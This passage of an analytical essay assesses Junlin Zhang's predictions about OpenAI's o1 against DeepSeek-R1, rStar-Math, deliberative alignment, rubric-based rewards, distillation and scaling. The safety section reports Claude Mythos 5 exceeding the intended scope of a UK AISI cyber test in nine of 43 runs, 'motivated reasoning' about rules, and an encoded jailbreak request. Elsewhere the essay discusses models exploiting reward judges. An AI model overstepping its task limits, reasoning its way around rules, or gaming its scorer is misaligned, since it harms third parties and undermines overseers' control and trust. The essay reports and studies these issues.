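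OpenAI may still have used them. It built o1 before DeepSeek released R1, and couldn't have known that the simple method would be enough. It may also have started with weaker models, for which the simple method wasn't enough. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on the AIME, and the method began to work only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Lambert says several sources suggest that this kind of training became viable only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

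R1 may also have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3-Base's training data included web pages with many answers written by those models. The answers probably didn't include o1's style of reasoning, since V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. DeepSeek also tested this by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1-preview. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the ordinary instruction-following version scored 7.9%. The score is low, but the improvement can't have come from copying o1's published reasoning.

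Even so, R1 should substantially lower confidence in Zhang's account of the rewards. A PRM had seemed necessary despite its expense, but after R1 it seemed optional. The o1 team's recollection that self-correction emerged when the model thought for longer also fits R1-Zero well. OpenAI could still have used a PRM in some part of o1's training, but o1's performance is no longer a reason to think so.

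### Did o1 need a new base model?

R1 is less useful for testing the pre-training conjecture. DeepSeek's table comparing the models leaves o1's architecture and size blank, and R1's success can't show what OpenAI started from.

DeepSeek-R1 does show that a model similar to o1 doesn't require fresh pre-training. Its base model, V3-Base, was also the basis of DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3. But V3-Base's training data contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek thought had taught it to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Results for small models also suggest that earlier training in mathematics helps. Qwen2-Math-7B, which was specialized for mathematics, improved with reinforcement learning, while the 7-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's early attempts did not. This wasn't a controlled comparison, so the models could have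 differed in other ways.

Lambert draws a stronger conclusion from MiMo, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. He says the proportion of mathematics and code in the training data before reinforcement learning limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. With only seven billion parameters, MiMo outscored o1-mini on mathematics and programming. Zhang was therefore probably right that logic-heavy data matters. The claim that OpenAI started from scratch is much more doubtful, because a developer can also change the mix of data late in pre-training.

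### Where search and step scores worked

DeepSeek's failures don't generalize to every model and task. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made MCTS and step-level scoring work on small models. Its search raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, 4.5 points above o1-preview, and raised a 3.8-billion-parameter model's score from 41.4% to 86.4%. On the AIME, the system solved an average of 8 of the 15 problems.

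Guan and colleagues trained two small models together, one to write solutions and one to evaluate steps. Over four rounds, search produced millions of solutions to 747,000 problems, and each round's solutions were used to train better versions of both models for the next. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that every step combined an explanation with Python code, which the system ran as a check. This avoids some of the problems DeepSeek had, because the code gives each step a clear boundary and a step can be discarded immediately if its code fails. Code that runs may still do the wrong calculation, however. Guan and colleagues also avoided training the evaluator on raw step scores, which are noisy, and used a "process preference model" instead.

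So the loop that Zhang borrowed from AlphaZero can work for language models, at least in mathematics. The case that o1 used it is weaker, because o1 had to handle many subjects in which steps can't be written as code, and rStar-Math's scores depend on searching while it answers. That extra search may be worthwhile for a small model, but R1 scored 97.3% on a 500-problem subset of MATH with a single chain of thought.

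Interest in judging the reasoning itself has since revived, including at DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) deals with proofs, which R1's training had left out. DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs and added a second check to catch reported faults that did not exist. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its proofs before submitting them. As the proofs became harder, DeepSeek spent more computation on checking them and used the results as new training data, without human labels. This method resembles the essay's account of o1 more than R1 does, but it is designed for a task that has no final answer to compare with a key.

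Where an answer key exists, researchers have mostly tried to add step-level feedback while keeping the reliable outcome reward. *VeriGate* does this within GRPO. *Recycling Failures* (2026) uses PRMs to find the faulty steps in failed attempts so that those attempts can still be used for training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and updates its reward model as the main model changes. This removes the separate labelling stage and should make outdated scores less of a problem.

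*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a solution is correct and rewards it only for getting that verdict right, yet the model also gets better at identifying which steps are wrong. Checking the steps helps it reach the right verdict, so the outcome reward encourages it to check them. If this works broadly, developers could train good step-level judges without the large collection of labelled steps that Zhang thought OpenAI needed.

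## The essay's predictions about safety, open-ended tasks, small models and scaling

Zhang also predicted what reasoning models would change, and these predictions could be right even if o1 had no thought factors or tree search. Baobao Algorithm Notes reports four predictions, on safety, open-ended tasks, small models and the limits of extra computation. Each gets only a sentence or two, so it's sometimes hard to tell how strong a claim Zhang was making.

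### Written safety rules

In 2024 the usual way to make a chat model safe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to score answers based on those preferences, and training makes the chat model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The training doesn't include the rules those people were applying, so the chat model has to learn them indirectly from the scores.

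Zhang expected a model with stronger logic to follow explicit rules, like those in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. A developer would improve the model's reasoning first, then give it the rules, and would need much less RLHF for safety. Zhang also guessed that OpenAI had moved o1's safety training to a separate, later stage.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a method for the o-series models that comes close to this:

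1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model safety-related requests along with the relevant policy text, and collects the resulting chains of thought and answers. A reward model that can see the policy filters them.
3. It deletes the policy text from the requests and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so the model has to learn the policy and how to reason about it.
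4. It applies reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to take payments for a porn site in a way the police can't trace. The user has encoded the request by shifting each letter 13 places and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, concludes that the encoding is a trick, and refuses. Better reasoning helps here because the encoded request contains no suspicious words.

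OpenAI reported that o1 resisted malicious prompts better than GPT-4o and other leading models while also refusing fewer harmless requests. The lower refusal rate matters because a model could resist every attack by refusing everything. But OpenAI compared whole models, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from the new safety data.

Zhang was right about the separate stage and about models reasoning from written rules. His prediction that less training would be needed was only partly right. OpenAI no longer needed people to write or label the example answers, but it still ran two rounds of safety training, and it put the rules in the prompt only to generate data. His comparison with Anthropic's constitution was also slightly inaccurate. According to OpenAI, Anthropic's method used the written principles only to produce training labels, and the model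 did not learn the text.

Deliberative alignment also seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in September that it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies, because step 3 trains the model on chains that discuss those policies. OpenAI may have meant only that it would not penalize bad thoughts, but training the model to cite the policies probably makes its chain of thought less revealing.

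### Whether better reasoning made models safer

OpenAI's tests mostly measured how a model answers a request. By 2026 models also worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with access to real computer systems. The harder problem was getting them to respect limits that hindered their work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk that its models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in its previous report. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its other claims concern its training methods, misalignment tests and monitoring.

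METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

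METR's main reason for reassurance gets weaker as models improve, whereas the case for low risk should get stronger if better reasoning reliably makes models safer. The review is limited evidence, though, because it wasn't designed to measure the effect of reasoning on safety. Jurkovic and colleagues also describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

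The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

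Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning especially complicates Zhang's prediction, because a model that is good at applying a rule may also be good at finding reasons why the rule doesn't apply. Reasoning seems to help models understand rules, but there is much less evidence that it makes models follow them under pressure.

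### Rewards for tasks without an answer key

The rewards DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning need an answer key or a program to check the result. Essays and medical advice have neither. Zhang hypothesized that a developer could write down the criteria for a good answer and turn them into a reward.

Researchers at the data company Scale AI tested this idea directly in July 2025. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. Another model judged each new answer against this list, or rubric. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

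r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

An "essential" criterion has a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7, an "optional" one 0.3, and avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. Suppose a question about sudden chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to tell the person to call an ambulance. An answer that meets only the other three scores 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66, which is high for an answer whose omission could be fatal. Gunjal and colleagues found that such fixed sums can be brittle. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

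They used these rewards to train a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1. The best version beat training on a judge's rating without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and by up to 7% on graduate-level science questions. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points. A further experiment on HealthBench helps to separate the causes:

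| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a rubric to the judge's rating raised the score by about eight points, but so did adding a reference answer, and using both raised it by twelve. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a good answer to start with, and good answers may be scarce in open-ended work. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the rating with a reference answer, which seems too strong for a difference of only 0.3 points on a test of 1,000 prompts.

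HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, and the same judge model scored answers in training and in the main evaluation. Some of the HealthBench gain could come from learning to write answers that judge scores highly. The science questions are multiple choice, so the smaller gain on them is better evidence that the model improved more generally.

Zhang's example was essay grading, where a teacher might apply one marking scheme to a whole class. A fixed list of general criteria did worse in these experiments because it missed the specific requirements of each question. The idea works, but it requires writing a new rubric for every question.

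Later research has taken the idea further. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites several projects that use rubrics to train language models on tasks without checkable answers. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is correct, much as a process reward does.

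*Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search* stays closer to Zhang's original design, using tree search to improve both the answering model and the reward model on open-domain questions. It reports better results from test-time compute. DeepSeek's worry that a model will learn to exploit whatever scores it, however, still applies to these methods. Rubrics presumably make exploitation harder, but not impossible, because they give the judge narrower decisions to make.

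### Small models and borrowed reasoning

Zhang thought developers could build strong small models through a "divide-and-conquer of ability". A compact model would handle language, training like o1's would provide the reasoning, and retrieval from an outside source would supply facts, so the model wouldn't have to store them all in its parameters.

DeepSeek's distilled models are an obvious test. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate text that a larger one has written. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 or so examples it had prepared for R1, and did no reinforcement learning on them. Its paper on R1 gives these scores:

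| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The seven-billion-parameter model is far ahead of GPT-4o on competition mathematics but only level with it on science, where a problem often depends on knowing a particular fact. The smallest model beats GPT-4o on the AIME, but its score on the science questions isn't far above the 25% that guessing would give. This is roughly what Zhang's division between reasoning and knowledge would predict, since a small network seems able to hold a lot of reasoning skill without much knowledge. But the science questions also require reasoning, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two.

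These models don't test the rest of the claim. They used no retrieval, and they still keep language, knowledge and reasoning in the same set of parameters. Their reasoning also came from a much larger model. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. Distillation shows that a small model can imitate good reasoning found by a large model, but not that it can develop such reasoning itself.

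A stronger teacher may not be essential, at least in mathematics. Guan and colleagues say their small models rivalled o1 without distillation from superior models, though the models used tree search while answering. The 2025 paper that lists Junlin Zhang as last author reports that its 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME, slightly above R1. That model was much weaker than larger ones on graduate-level science, so the gap in knowledge remained.

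Retrieval might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it, because a model needs some knowledge of a subject to search for the right thing and recognize a bad source. A convincing test would be to give a small reasoning model a search tool and compare it with a large model on questions that need both facts and several steps of inference.

### How far extra thinking goes

Zhang predicted that drawing more samples or searching a deeper tree would help on easy and moderate problems but reach a ceiling on hard logical ones. To raise the ceiling, a developer would have to improve the model's logical ability in pre-training.

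The arithmetic of best-of-N sampling supports this. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 20 attempts will usually produce a correct answer. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, 20 attempts are almost useless, 1,000 give about a 10% chance of success, and an even chance takes roughly 6,900. Correct answers are also harder to identify at that rate, because a scorer that wrongly approves one in 1,000 bad answers will approve about ten bad answers for every good one.

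These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and the success rate is fixed. A single long chain of thought can do better, because the model can use what it found in a failed attempt to choose the next one. The ceiling therefore depends on both how hard the problem is and how the model uses the extra compute.

Zhang returned to scaling in February 2025, in an essay on what DeepSeek-R1 implied for scaling laws, the regular relationships between computation and performance. *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?*, by Zhang's friend Li Wei (writing as 立委, 2025), reports the argument and the discussion that followed. In this account, progress comes in successive S-shaped curves, each rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Models first learn language, which is dense in ordinary text. Common sense is sparser and takes more computation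 to learn. Logical reasoning is sparser still, so reinforcement learning on synthetic data becomes a better use of computation than training on additional ordinary text.

Zhang also distinguished between scaling laws for pre-training, for the reinforcement learning that follows it and for test-time compute. Li doubted that the last two were separate. R1's users could switch its reasoning on or off, but they couldn't make it think for longer to get a better answer, because training had determined the length of its chain of thought. Li argued that without a way to adjust the compute, there was no meaningful test-time scaling law. Li added that longer thinking delays every answer, whereas longer pre-training delays only the model's release.

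In *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* (2025), written a few weeks later, Li says Zhang agreed that users could not yet control test-time compute. By then Li had begun to see a way around this in OpenAI's "deep research" feature, which split a question into parts, searched for sources and wrote a report. With o3-mini selected, an ordinary answer took a minute or two, while deep research could take up to ten. Li considered this only a precursor of test-time scaling. The example also doesn't isolate the effect of extra compute, because the longer runs had access to new information.

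Li's objection was fair about R1's chat interface but too broad for reasoning models in general. Anyone running R1 could have sampled it many times and taken the most common answer, as OpenAI did with o1. OpenAI's later gpt-oss models had a setting for reasoning effort and scored higher at higher settings.

There is better evidence that the reinforcement learning curve can flatten. Wu and six co-authors (2025) note that training with checkable rewards often plateaus after thousands of steps, when more computation brings much smaller gains. They attribute this to narrow exploration, since the model makes only a few attempts at each problem and may never find the important lines of reasoning. To get past the plateau, their DeepSearch method adds Monte Carlo tree search, which Zhang expected in o1, to training.

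Results from 2026 show that any limit on how hard a problem models can solve has risen considerably. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, in tasks that would take people weeks.

This counts against a strong reading of Zhang's prediction, that extra thinking would help little with very hard logical problems. It doesn't show how much of the progress came from test-time compute, because the models had also improved since 2024. Zhang could still be right that a given model reaches a limit that only better training can raise. Testing that would require running one model with many amounts of test-time compute on problems of known difficulty.
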